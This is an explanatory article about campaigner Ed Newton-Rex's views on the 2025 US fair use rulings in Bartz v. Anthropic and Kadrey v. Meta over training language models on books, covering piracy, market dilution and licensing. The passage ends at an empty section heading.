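# Ed Newton-Rex on the Anthropic and Meta copyright rulings and the Anthropic settlement

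## Who Newton-Rex is and what the courts had to decide

Ed Newton-Rex is a composer and former technology executive who campaigns against training generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California issued the first US rulings on whether a company may train a language model on books without asking the authors. Both found for the companies, Anthropic and Meta, on the training itself, under the defence of fair use, which allows some copying of protected work without permission. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion over books it had taken from pirate libraries, online collections of books copied without permission. Newton-Rex had taken a public position on fair use well before the rulings, and gave up a senior job over the issue in 2023.

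### From AI music to a resignation

Newton-Rex founded Jukedeck, one of the earliest start-ups to generate music with AI, in 2010, according to his King's College London profile. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought the company in 2019, and he went on to run ByteDance's AI music lab. He later led the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. His team there built Stable Audio, a music generator. Stability trained it on licensed music and shared the revenue with the rights-holders, so by the time he resigned he had released a commercial product that did not need a fair use defence.

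In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, a statement published by the trade site Music Business Worldwide, Newton-Rex traced his departure from Stability to a US Copyright Office consultation on generative AI. The Office had asked for public comments, and Stability replied with a 23-page submission. On the first page, the company called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use" of existing content, protected by fair use. Newton-Rex disagreed and had failed to change the prevailing view inside the company. He added that most large AI developers took the same position, and that Stability was in many ways more nuanced than some of its competitors. The statement dates from November 2023, about nineteen months before the first ruling. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted it on 15 November.

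His one-paragraph legal argument was based on the fourth factor of the fair use test, which requires courts to consider the effect of the copying on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". He wrote that today's models "can clearly be used to create works that compete with" the works in their training data, so he did not see how training such models on copyrighted work could be fair use.

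He then turned from the law to a moral argument, remarking that nobody had designed fair use with generative AI in mind. He argued that companies worth billions of dollars were using creators' work without permission to produce content that often competes with it, in a society where creators depend on copyright for their living. He found this unacceptable regardless of what the law allowed. He also called himself a supporter of generative AI, which he had worked on for 13 years.

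The distinction between the legal and moral arguments matters for understanding what he said later. A judge who finds fair use has rejected the legal claim, at least on the evidence in that case. Such a ruling doesn't decide the moral claim, so someone who holds it can consistently accept that a court read the law correctly and still think the outcome is wrong.

### Fairly Trained

After Newton-Rex resigned, people asked him which companies trained in the fairer way he described. He told Scientific American in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that a certificate seemed the quickest way to make them visible. This idea led to Fairly Trained, a non-profit. The Next Web's *Certificates for copyright-compliant AI are here* reported its launch on 18 January 2024.

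Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a developer's training data to be licensed by contract from someone with the rights, available under a suitable open licence, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model it uses to make synthetic data. Applicants must also check what rights their suppliers hold and keep records of the data used in each training run. Depending on revenue, they pay $150 to $500 to apply and $500 to $6,000 a year after that. A deal with a record label or stock-image library counts as consent, even if the musician or photographer dealt only with the label or library.

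Fairly Trained does not certify developers that rely on a fair use defence, because it treats that reliance as a sign that the rights-holders have not agreed. At launch it had certified nine companies, all working in images, singing voices or music, the field Newton-Rex knew. None made a general text model, the kind of AI the two California judges would have to consider, and The Next Web pointed out that ChatGPT and other text generators would not qualify.

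### The four factors, and why training raises the question

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh in deciding whether a use, such as a critic printing one paragraph of a new novel in a newspaper review, is fair.

1. *The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.* The novelist wrote the paragraph to tell a story and the critic copies it to comment on the writing. Copying for a new purpose or with a new character is called transformative use, and it weighs in favour of fair use. The newspaper is a business, which weighs a little the other way.
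2. *The nature of the copied work.* A novel is highly creative, so this factor favours the novelist.
3. *The amount copied, in relation to the whole.* One paragraph out of three hundred pages is very little.
4. *The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.* Hardly anyone will read the review as a replacement for the novel. If the newspaper printed every chapter, many people would.

The critic would almost certainly win, but judges don't decide such cases by counting three factors against one. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, explained that the factors all help answer one question, which is whether the new use is likely to substitute for the original in the market and so weaken the incentive to create. He also quoted the Supreme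 Court's 1985 description of the fourth factor as "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use".

Newton-Rex had therefore rested his case on a strong point, but his argument had two gaps. He did not discuss the first factor, although Stability had used the word "transformative" on its opening page. He also relied on the models' ability to produce works that compete with their training data, whether or not those works copy anything. Courts had not typically counted that sort of competition as harm under the fourth factor. The theory that they should is now called market dilution, and the two California judges disagreed about it.

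Training a model on a novel involves copyright because it requires making many copies of the book, unlike reading a borrowed novel and learning from it. William Alsup, the judge in the Anthropic case, described these copies in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from the company's digital library into a training set. They then made a cleaned copy, without items such as headers and page numbers, and converted that into a "tokenized" copy, in which short runs of characters become numbers. The training process copied the tokenized version repeatedly. The authors also contended that the finished model held a compressed copy of the book, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that they were right. Anthropic admitted that it would be impractical even to estimate the total number of copies.

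Authors have the exclusive right to reproduce their work, so each of these copies needs either permission or a legal excuse. Meta did not dispute that the authors suing it had made a prima facie case of infringement, so the outcome depended on fair use, a defence that the company has to prove. A company that loses may not have to give up its model, because, as Chhabria noted, a defendant whose fair use defence fails will often just have to pay for a licence. Newton-Rex wants companies to obtain training licences, which are permissions to use a work to train an AI model.

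### Who sued, and over which books

Three American writers filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 19 August 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Nine of their books were at issue. Four were novels by Andrea Bartz, including *The Lost Night* and *We Were Never Here*. Two were non-fiction books by Charles Graeber, *The Good Nurse* and *The Breakthrough*, which is about immunotherapy for cancer. The other three were by Kirk Wallace Johnson, including *The Feather Thief*, about a natural history heist. Anthropic had downloaded at least six of the nine from pirate libraries, and it later bought and scanned print copies of all nine. The writers sued in a class action, in which a few named people represent a large group with the same claim, but Alsup had not yet decided whether to allow the class when he ruled on fair use.

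*Kadrey v. Meta* was the older case, begun in 2023. Its thirteen plaintiffs were mostly well-known novelists, but their works also included plays, essays and memoirs. Among the works were Sarah Silverman's comic memoir *The Bedwetter*, Rachel Louise Snyder's study of domestic violence *No Visible Bruises*, and two Pulitzer-winning novels, Junot Díaz's *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* and Andrew Sean Greer's *Less*. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books and used them to train its Llama models. All thirteen said they would have been open to licensing their books for training, but neither Meta nor any other company had ever approached them about it.

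Both cases reached summary judgment, a decision a judge can make without a trial when the evidence leaves no material fact in dispute. Anthropic asked for it in March 2025. In the Meta case both sides asked for it. The authors argued that Meta's copying could not be fair use, and Meta argued that it had to be. The thirteen authors had hoped to represent everyone whose copyrighted work had gone into Llama, but Meta proposed that the court first decide their individual claims, and Chhabria agreed. He described this as a trade-off for a defendant, which may win early and avoid the expense of fighting a whole class but leaves everyone except the named plaintiffs free to sue.

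### How far a district court's ruling reaches

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 and Chhabria on 25 June. Both sit in the Northern District of California. *Making Sense of the First Two*, by the law firm Manatt, counts their rulings as the first two on fair use in generative AI. A judge in Delaware had earlier ruled against a company that trained an AI tool for finding court opinions, but he stressed that the tool did not write new content.

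A district judge's decision settles the dispute between the parties. Another district judge may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it, even in the same district. A federal trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals and the Supreme Court. On the morning of 25 June, Semafor's *Judge sides with Anthropic on using books to train models* (2025) described Alsup's decision as a blow to the authors, artists and publishers suing AI companies. The same day Chhabria, who had read the decision, called one of its main analogies "inapt" and reached his own result by different reasoning. Alsup had likewise passed over the Delaware ruling in favour of one from New York that he thought closer to the facts of his case.

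Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, in the Skadden law firm's memorandum *Fair Use and AI Training*, counted some 40 lawsuits over training data at the time. They thought much of the press had mistaken two narrow rulings for sweeping endorsements of fair use, and they expected appeals. Newton-Rex and others who commented that week were responding to the views of two trial judges, each based on the evidence in a single case.

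### Where he comments

Newton-Rex publishes most of his quick reactions on X. He also writes for newspapers, gives interviews and has a newsletter. Hachette Book Group's *Ed Newton-Rex* introduces him as a "former tech executive turned campaigner for creators' rights" whose articles have run in *The Times* and *The Guardian*. Neither Hachette nor King's College London mentions any legal training, and he is best read as a campaigner who follows the litigation closely. He also has allies in the litigation, including Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers. She joined Fairly Trained's advisory committee at its launch, and her association later filed a brief supporting the authors against Meta.

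The dates of his pieces need checking because some titles are misleading. Copyright Alliance's *Blogs and Articles on Artificial Intelligence* dates his *Hollywood Reporter* column "Creators Are Losing the AI Copyright Battle. We Have to Keep Fighting" to 16 April 2025, more than two months before either ruling, although the title sounds like a response to both.

Much of the rest concerns AI training in general, and in it he often returns to the premise of his resignation statement. Newton-Rex argued in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that training harms creators because it improves a model that will compete with them, and that companies should therefore have to ask first. One of his examples involved his former employer, Stability AI. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with the company, only 10% did. He made the point about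 competition on X on 15 February 2024, when OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora. He made it again on 25 January 2026, in a post collected by the tracking site LunarCrush, arguing that a company trying to build a machine capable of any intellectual task is by definition trying to compete with its training data. He therefore still held the factual premise of his 2023 argument seven months after the rulings, but neither post is evidence of what he thought of Alsup's or Chhabria's reasoning.

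## Judge Alsup's ruling on Anthropic and Newton-Rex's objections

Anthropic told Alsup that it had copied the authors' books only to train its models. If he had accepted that, a finding that training was fair use might have excused every copy the company made, including more than seven million from pirate libraries. The authors replied that Anthropic had first built a permanent library and then trained models on selections from it. They objected separately to its scanning of printed books. In the *Order on Fair Use*, Alsup followed the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which requires courts to judge each use of a work separately, so he applied the four fair use factors three times.

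| Factor | Training models on the books | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated copies in a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Market effect | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

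The second factor weighed against Anthropic every time because all the books, including the non-fiction, contained original expression, and Alsup accepted that the company had chosen them for that expression.

### Training the models

On the first factor, Alsup called the training "transformative — spectacularly so". Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a model could respond to new prompts with new writing. He relied heavily on the fact that the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy of their work. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public, and Alsup compared this with Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool would display. He wrote that the authors "would have a different case" if the outputs had infringed.

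The authors had likened training a model to training a person to read and write, and argued that they could refuse permission for it. Alsup used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, reasoning that readers may have to pay to get a book, but not each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted their creative expression, and had evidence that the company prized "good writing" of the sort an editor would approve. Alsup answered that a person who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not break the law.

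Copying whole books usually counts against fair use under the third factor, but Alsup gave more weight to how much of each book reached the public, which on this record was nothing. The authors argued, more persuasively in his view, that Anthropic could have trained its models without their books, or without any books, for instance by hiring writers to produce examples. He accepted that this was possible but held that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. A model needs billions of words, which means millions of books if it trains on books alone and hundreds of thousands if books are a small part of the mix. He reasoned that at that volume, using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other.

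The authors' main argument on the fourth factor was that trained models would cause an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed they were right, but wrote that their complaint was no different from objecting that "training schoolchildren to write well" would have the same result. He wrote that copyright law does not protect authors from this kind of competition, and so rejected the central premise of Newton-Rex's 2023 legal argument as a matter of law.

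Alsup treated lost licence fees similarly. He assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to exploit it. That conclusion depends on the rest of his analysis, because if training were not fair use, authors would be entitled to charge for it.

### The pirate library

Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded the 196,640 books in Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies from LibGen that June. The company downloaded at least two million more from PiLiMi in July 2022. It could have bought books, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic meant to keep the files forever, and kept even books it had decided not to use for training.

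Because of this retention, Alsup rejected the claim that everything served training. He found that Anthropic had built a general-purpose library of the kind that universities and companies pay for, and that building it was a separate use that was not transformative. He cited the company's own lawyer, who had said that you "can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you like. Under the third fair use factor, he found that almost any unauthorised copying was too much when the aim was to collect every available book in case some might prove useful. Under the fourth, he found that each pirated copy displaced a sale. Anthropic objected that the loss of one sale was too small to matter, and Alsup replied that he had to consider what would happen if the law let everyone do the same.

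Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages. He added that buying a book after stealing it would not clear Anthropic of liability, though it might affect the statutory damages, which the law sets within a range for each work. He also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even to train a model on it at once and then delete it, but he did not decide that question. The authors had won on piracy and lost on training, and the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, called the outcome a mixed decision. In a statement to the legal news service Law360 the next day, Anthropic focused on the training ruling, quoting Alsup's phrase "spectacularly so".

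Alsup treated training copies the same whether they were made from bought or pirated books. Anthropic was therefore liable for how it had acquired and stored the books, not for the models it trained on them. Newton-Rex tends not to separate the two issues. In February 2026, in posts collected by LunarCrush, he listed models trained on pirated books and concluded that the AI industry "was built on piracy". He also contrasted Mann with Aaron Swartz, the programmer who faced felony charges and up to $3 million in fines for downloading academic articles, from which he made no money. Alsup's ruling supports Newton-Rex's complaint about the downloading, but not the further idea that a model is unlawful because its developer trained it on stolen books.

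### Whether models learn as people do

LunarCrush's selection of Newton-Rex's posts includes none about Alsup's ruling from the week he issued it. The selected posts from 26 and 30 June 2025 are about other subjects. On 2 November 2025, in a list of recent gains for creatives, Newton-Rex acknowledged that the Anthropic decision had favoured the AI companies, but added that the judge in the Meta case strongly disagreed. He did not discuss Alsup's reasoning.

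He has written much more about the comparison between AI training and human learning, which Alsup used under the first and fourth factors. In one post, he rejected as untrue the argument that if AI companies infringe copyright, so do human creators who learn from other people's work. He cited the US Copyright Office, which he said had pointed out that the law also restricts what humans may do. The post's ID on X dates it to 03:15 UTC on 22 June 2025, the day before the ruling, so it cannot be a reply to Alsup. Newton-Rex still stood by the post on 9 February 2026, when he linked to it in a reply to another user.

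In a post on 25 October 2025, Newton-Rex wrote that people who learn do not make copies subject to copyright law, whereas AI companies do. He called the training process blind copying and listed technical differences from human learning, such as cleaning and tokenising text and minimising a loss, a numerical measure of the model's errors. In a May 2024 post, which he shared again in November 2025, he wrote that artists have learned from one another for centuries and that anyone who creates something expects other artists to learn from it. He did not think this could justify training a commercial model without permission.

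Alsup could accept most of this without changing his decision. His account of training included the copying, cleaning and tokenising, and he never held that a model learns by the same process as a person. The point that Newton-Rex took from the Copyright Office is also consistent with the ruling, because Alsup too thought that wanting to learn from a book does not entitle anyone to a free copy. That point helps the authors over the pirate library but does little for them where Anthropic had paid for the book.

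The argument from expectation is closer to the real disagreement between Alsup and Newton-Rex. Alsup asked what a copyright owner "rightly could expect to control", and concluded that this did not include training a model to write new text. Newton-Rex starts from what artists actually expected when they published, which was that humans would read and imitate their work. A court can say that the law never protected that expectation, but it must explain why the arrival of machines makes no difference.

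The schoolchildren comparison is weak because a teacher who trains a child produces one more writer, while a company that trains a model can supply a writing tool to millions of people. Alsup allowed for this difference in scale by assuming an explosion of competing works, but he did not explain why it was irrelevant. He cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court decision, for the principle that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Accolade had copied Sega's game cartridges to learn the functional requirements for making compatible games. Anthropic, as Alsup accepted, wanted books for the quality of their expression, so the precedent is an imperfect fit for this case.

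Others found the comparison persuasive. *A Major Risk to AI Development Just Decreased*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published that week, called the ruling reasonable because people may learn from books to write better but may not reproduce them verbatim. The writer, who disclaimed any legal expertise, also expected the ruling to be good for AI progress. *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (Konnath, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic again compared Claude's learning to human reading, this time in its defence against music companies.

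### The used books

Newton-Rex's most specific criticism of conduct that Alsup approved concerns Anthropic's lawful book purchases. Anthropic had grown uneasy about training on pirated books by February 2024, when it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about training licences and let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought they might have led to agreements like the one another large technology company soon reached with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, from distributors and retailers. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

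On 13 February 2026, Newton-Rex wrote that Anthropic had found "the one way of buying books that means no money goes to authors". He put the spending at tens of millions of dollars, and said the company had bought the books in batches of tens of thousands and had them scanned and pulped in Illinois. Anthropic called the operation Project Panama, and he wrote that it used a codename because it did not want people to know about it. He also mentioned the abandoned talks with publishers. His claim that authors get no money needs a small correction, since Alsup found only that the books were "often" used, and new copies would normally earn their authors a royalty. He is right that authors get nothing from the resale of second-hand copies.

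Section 109(a) of the Copyright Act lets anyone who owns a lawfully made copy of a book resell or destroy it. Scanning is harder to justify because it makes a new copy. Anthropic wanted Alsup to excuse the scanning as a step towards training, but he excused it on the narrower ground that each digital file replaced a printed book, saving space and making the text searchable. Anthropic had also not shared the files outside the company. He compared this with the Supreme Court's 1984 *Betamax* decision, which allowed people to record television programmes and watch them later. Those viewers ended up with an extra copy, while Anthropic had only as many copies as it had bought. The pulping that Newton-Rex finds objectionable therefore helped the company in court, because keeping the paper books would have left it with two copies for every one it had paid for.

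Alsup also assumed that, without the used books, Anthropic would have bought digital copies directly from the authors, and that they could have charged more for them. He held that the law gives authors no right to divide the market that way. Anthropic also argued that piracy should not count against it because it could have bought used copies without paying the authors anything, but Alsup replied that it had stolen the books instead.

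Newton-Rex's post does not accuse Anthropic of breaking the law by scanning. He knew of the ruling, since he replied "Yes Alsup in Bartz" to another user that day. In another reply the same afternoon, he wrote that authors should decide whether Anthropic's exploitation of their work is valuable to them. A week earlier he had publicised a document, unsealed in the case, in which by his account Amodei argued that it would be fair to share profits with the people behind the training data. These are moral arguments about consent and fair payment, and as legal claims they would conflict with Alsup's rulings on scanning and on training licences. The moral case still needs a reason why Anthropic owes authors something that an ordinary buyer of a second-hand novel does not. Newton-Rex's long-standing complaint about competition offers one, because the ordinary buyer is not building a product that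 can replace the novelist.

### Memorisation

On 8 January 2026, Newton-Rex cited a Stanford paper in which researchers extracted copyrighted text from four commercial models, including 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* from a version of Claude. He said some courts had claimed that models do not memorise their training data, and he called that claim false. Alsup had not said this; he assumed that the models had memorised the plaintiffs' books and still found the training transformative, so further proof of memorisation would not have changed his decision.

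Proof that users can extract the text of books from Claude is a greater threat to Alsup's reasoning. He relied on a record in which Anthropic's filters stopped infringing text from reaching users, and he said authors could bring a new case if that changed. Authors who could extract their own books from Claude would have evidence that Bartz, Graeber and Johnson never offered. They would still have to persuade a court that such copies harm the market for a book even if only a determined researcher could obtain them.

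## Judge Chhabria's ruling on Meta and the argument from market dilution

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), two days after Alsup ruled for Anthropic. He used much of his 40-page order to explain why companies that do what Meta did should usually lose. He began by asking whether it is illegal to train generative AI on protected works without permission, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He still granted Meta summary judgment, because the thirteen authors suing Meta had "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

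### How Meta won

On the first three fair use factors, Chhabria reached much the same results as Alsup. He found the training highly transformative, since people read the authors' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate text or write code. The creative nature of the books favoured the authors but counted for little. The amount copied favoured Meta, even though it copied entire books, because a whole book does more to train a model than half of one.

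Chhabria disagreed with Alsup on the fourth factor. He thought a highly transformative use can still fail the test if it damages the market for the original enough. But because the first factor favoured Meta so strongly, the authors needed to win the fourth decisively.

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least shortly afterwards. The plaintiffs offered no empirical evidence in reply. Chhabria wrote that if they had presented any evidence of market dilution that a jury could use, the fourth factor would have had to go to trial. Without it, he found for Meta, a conclusion he admitted "may be in significant tension with reality".

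### Three kinds of market harm

Chhabria considered three ways training might damage the market for a book. The most direct is that the model reproduces the book, so people read the output instead. Meta had trained Llama not to do this, and neither side's expert could get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of it, even with prompts designed for the purpose. An appeals court had found no significant harm from Google's book search, even though it showed users scattered snippets amounting to as much as 16% of a book.

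The authors relied mainly on lost licence fees. They and Meta argued about whether a market for training licences existed or would develop, but Chhabria called the question irrelevant, because in any fair use case the copyright owner can say that the defendant should have paid for the use in dispute. If that counted as harm, the owner would win the fourth factor every time. He still expected companies to buy licences wherever training turned out not to be fair use, and noted that Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on them.

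Chhabria thought the market dilution argument could win. Meta and a group of law professors argued that a model's outputs matter only if they themselves infringe copyright. Chhabria answered that someone who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other. He wrote that courts had rarely needed to consider such indirect substitution because a single similar book does little damage, but a language model can generate millions of them.

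The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. It was Chhabria who repeatedly raised the possibility of a flooded market at the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The authors could point only to an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI-generated books were flooding Amazon, which left four questions unanswered:

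1. Could Llama, as opposed to some other model, write such books, or would it soon be able to?
2. Did those books compete with the plaintiffs' own, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir?
3. How many sales did they take, and was the effect likely to grow?
4. How much worse off were the authors than if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books?

The last is probably the hardest to answer, because a model trained only on out-of-copyright books might also produce competing works. Chhabria saw plenty of evidence that training on books makes a model more creative and better at long texts, so he presumed that the difference would be real, although nobody had measured it.

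Chhabria expected the harm from market dilution to vary with the kind of work. He thought the markets for images, news reports and gardening guides especially vulnerable, because buyers care relatively little about who made them. He also thought the typical romance or spy novel vulnerable, along with lesser-known biographies of Lyndon B. Johnson, though probably not Robert Caro's. People read memoirs and Agatha Christie's novels because of who wrote them, but he saw a danger that AI-generated books would stop the next Christie from getting noticed. Most of the thirteen plaintiffs were famous novelists, so they were poorly placed to make this argument.

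### Where he and Alsup disagreed

Chhabria objected to Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He accused Alsup of "blowing off the most important factor". The Authors Guild, which thought Alsup was wrong to accept the comparison, was pleased that Chhabria had rejected it. But scale also helped Meta under the first factor, where Chhabria reasoned that a tool anyone can use may multiply creative expression in a way that teaching individuals does not.

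Chhabria also read *Sega v. Accolade*, which Alsup had cited on competition, more narrowly than Alsup did. The competing games in that case gained nothing from the creative expression in the code that Accolade copied. Llama writes better because Meta trained it on the expression in books, so Chhabria did not accept that competition from its outputs was "legitimate" in the same sense.

Chhabria wrote more sympathetically about authors than Alsup had, but his ruling on pirated books was more favorable to the AI company. Meta had downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries, after its attempts to license books stalled. Alsup had judged Anthropic's library separately from its training, but Chhabria held that a court must consider downloading in light of its ultimate purpose. Since Meta's purpose was training, he found the downloads transformative too. The evidence also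 differed. Anthropic had kept books it did not intend to train on, while two Meta employees knew of no downloads that had served any purpose except training and related experiments.

### What the order left open

The order bound only the thirteen plaintiffs, and Chhabria stressed that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. PBS suggested that Meta's victory could prove pyrrhic because he seemed to be inviting other authors to bring better-prepared cases. His prediction about those cases is not binding. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) and ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, both classed his remarks in favour of authors as dicta, which are comments that are not needed to decide the case and that later courts do not have to follow.

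One claim survived, which was that Meta had distributed the authors' books. Distribution is a separate right from reproduction, and neither side had asked for summary judgment on it. Meta had downloaded the libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default also sends pieces of a file to other users during and after the download. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent uploads after the download but apparently not during it. The authors said that Meta must therefore have distributed some of what it took, and Meta replied that this did not mean it had distributed their books. Another claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, failed on 27 June because Chhabria had already found the copying to be fair use, a reason quoted by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025).

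### Newton-Rex's reading of the ruling

None of the posts that LunarCrush dates to June or July 2025 mentions the Meta decision. In his list of gains on 2 November, Newton-Rex wrote that the Meta judge had disagreed with the Anthropic ruling "the next day" (it was two days later) and had said that many instances of training would not be fair use. The paraphrase is restrained, since Chhabria had said "most", but Newton-Rex did not mention in that item that Meta had won.

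Whether the ruling counts as a gain for creators depends on what they do with it. It gives them a federal judge's detailed account of how to beat a fair use defence, but it sets no precedent, and the thirteen who sued lost their main claim. The order also set back Newton-Rex's campaign for training licences, because Chhabria agreed with Alsup that lost licence fees do not count as market harm. Newton-Rex described the legal position more exactly on 14 November, when he called unlicensed training in the US "possibly illegal" and noted that lawsuits were pending.

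### Competition as Newton-Rex argues it

Newton-Rex's version of the argument is shorter than Chhabria's and has fewer conditions. On 14 October 2025 he posted a single sentence saying that generative AI competes with the work it trains on and with the people who made that work. The legal test directly covers only competition with the work. Its fourth factor concerns the market for a copied work, so an illustrator who loses next year's commissions has not necessarily lost any sales of the drawings a company copied. Chhabria came closer to covering harm to creators by treating the incentive to create as what copyright protects, but he still asked about the market for the plaintiffs' existing books.

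On 21 October Newton-Rex recommended a new paper which, by his account, showed that readers prefer AI-generated writing "when done right" and that it costs 99.7% less to produce. He concluded that training on copyrighted work should not count as fair use. The finding is relevant to Chhabria's third question because readers who prefer AI prose may buy it, but the preference alone does not show that human writers have lost sales. On 3 November he called the weekly appearance of AI music in the charts "more proof". Ten days later he publicised figures from the streaming service Deezer showing that 34% of uploaded songs were AI-generated. A court could accept that as evidence that AI music is flooding the market, but it would also need to know how many people listened to those songs and what they would otherwise have played.

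Newton-Rex's January 2026 argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines capable of any intellectual task, rests on what companies are trying to do, so he thought it did not matter whether they succeed. This has some force as a moral argument about intentions, but it fits Chhabria's analysis badly. Under the fourth fair use factor, a court looks for actual or likely harm to a market, and a company's ambition does not establish either. Purpose does matter under the first factor, and Chhabria suggested that training might be less transformative if a developer designed a model specifically to produce competing works. But he contrasted this with training a general-purpose model, a category that would include AGI.

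The Amodei document that Newton-Rex publicised on 5 February may be more useful to a plaintiff. Newton-Rex says Amodei also wrote in it that models would in the long run outcompete the people who created their training data. An author could present that to a jury as a forecast from someone who builds the product, but it would not establish which works would lose sales or how many sales they would lose.

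### The survey of British creatives

On 2 February 2026, Newton-Rex cited a report on the website of the Independent Society of Musicians, a British professional body, about how AI was affecting creative workers. According to the figures he quoted, 58% of photographers had lost work to AI, 32% of illustrators had lost commissions to it, and 86% of authors said it had reduced their earnings. He wrote that every new piece of evidence confirmed that generative AI competes with the work it trains on, and called on the government to step in.

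These numbers are striking evidence of hardship, and the figure for photographers covers a market that Chhabria considered especially exposed. They would help a plaintiff answer his third question, about the size of the effect, though a court would want to know how the researchers chose their respondents and whether the respondents could tell why they had lost work. A photographer may know that a client switched to an image generator, but an author whose royalties fall can seldom be sure of the cause.

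The other three questions would remain. The percentages do not identify a model, so they could not show that Llama, or any other defendant's product, caused the loss of work. They cover whole professions, while a court must consider the market for particular books or photographs. They also do not separate the effect of AI in general from the effect of training it on copyrighted work without permission. Even a licensed music generator like Newton-Rex's Stable Audio can leave composers with less work, and those losses would not show whether unlicensed training is fair use.

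A plaintiff could use the survey as background for an expert who had studied sales of the plaintiff's own works. The thirteen authors lost partly because they had no such evidence. It might have been enough to get them to a jury, but it would not prove that training is unlawful. Newton-Rex's claim that all the new evidence points one way needs qualifying, since Meta's expert looked for an effect on book sales and found none, although the period studied was short.

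### The case against dilution, and for it

The most serious objection to the market dilution argument is that copyright leaves ideas, genres and styles free for anyone to use. A romance novelist cannot stop others from writing romances, so it seems odd to count a flood of new ones as an injury to copyright. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose article Chhabria cited, argued that harm from a model's outputs should count only when the outputs infringe. Chhabria answers that the authors are complaining about the copying of their whole books to build the model, and that the competing works are the resulting damage. They disagree about whether damage from lawful works can make the earlier copying unlawful. The text of the fourth factor does not settle this, because it refers only to the effect on the market.

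Mass Law Blog added that dilution revives the circular reasoning Chhabria had rejected over licence fees. That seems mistaken, because dilution concerns lost sales of books, a market that exists whatever a court decides about training. The blog was more convincing when it suggested that collective or compulsory licensing schemes, set up by statute, might handle such a broad problem better than individual lawsuits. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the same training run could be fair use of Caro's biography of Johnson but infringe the copyright in a less famous one, and a developer could hardly know in advance which books it could lawfully use.

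In September 2026, the US Justice Department sided with the AI companies in a filing in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, where *The New York Times* is among the plaintiffs. Mike Masnick defended the filing in Techdirt's *fair use* section. He called its national security argument weak but thought its argument about competition between AI companies was much better. The department argued that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and most of the money would go to established media. Chhabria had ridiculed the idea that licensing would stop AI development, saying that companies expecting billions or trillions of dollars could pay, but that does not help a small developer.

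The department also argued that authors with few resources can use AI to compete, for example by generating an image for an article that would otherwise need a photographer or a licence. The photographer loses work in that example, which Newton-Rex counts as harm. Chhabria would let a court weigh the benefit to the author, since he accepted that help in creating new expression is relevant to the fourth factor. Before the department intervened, a technology lobbying group had asked President Trump to have it back AI companies in these lawsuits. On 28 October 2025 Newton-Rex called the request "astonishingly brazen" and took it as a sign that the companies feared losing.

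The US Copyright Office had supported the dilution argument in a May 2025 report, the month before the two rulings. It read the statute's reference to market effects broadly, and argued that the speed and scale of AI output threatened to dilute markets for works of the same kind as those in the training data. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office thought that some training uses might qualify as fair and others might not.

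### The theory in the courts since

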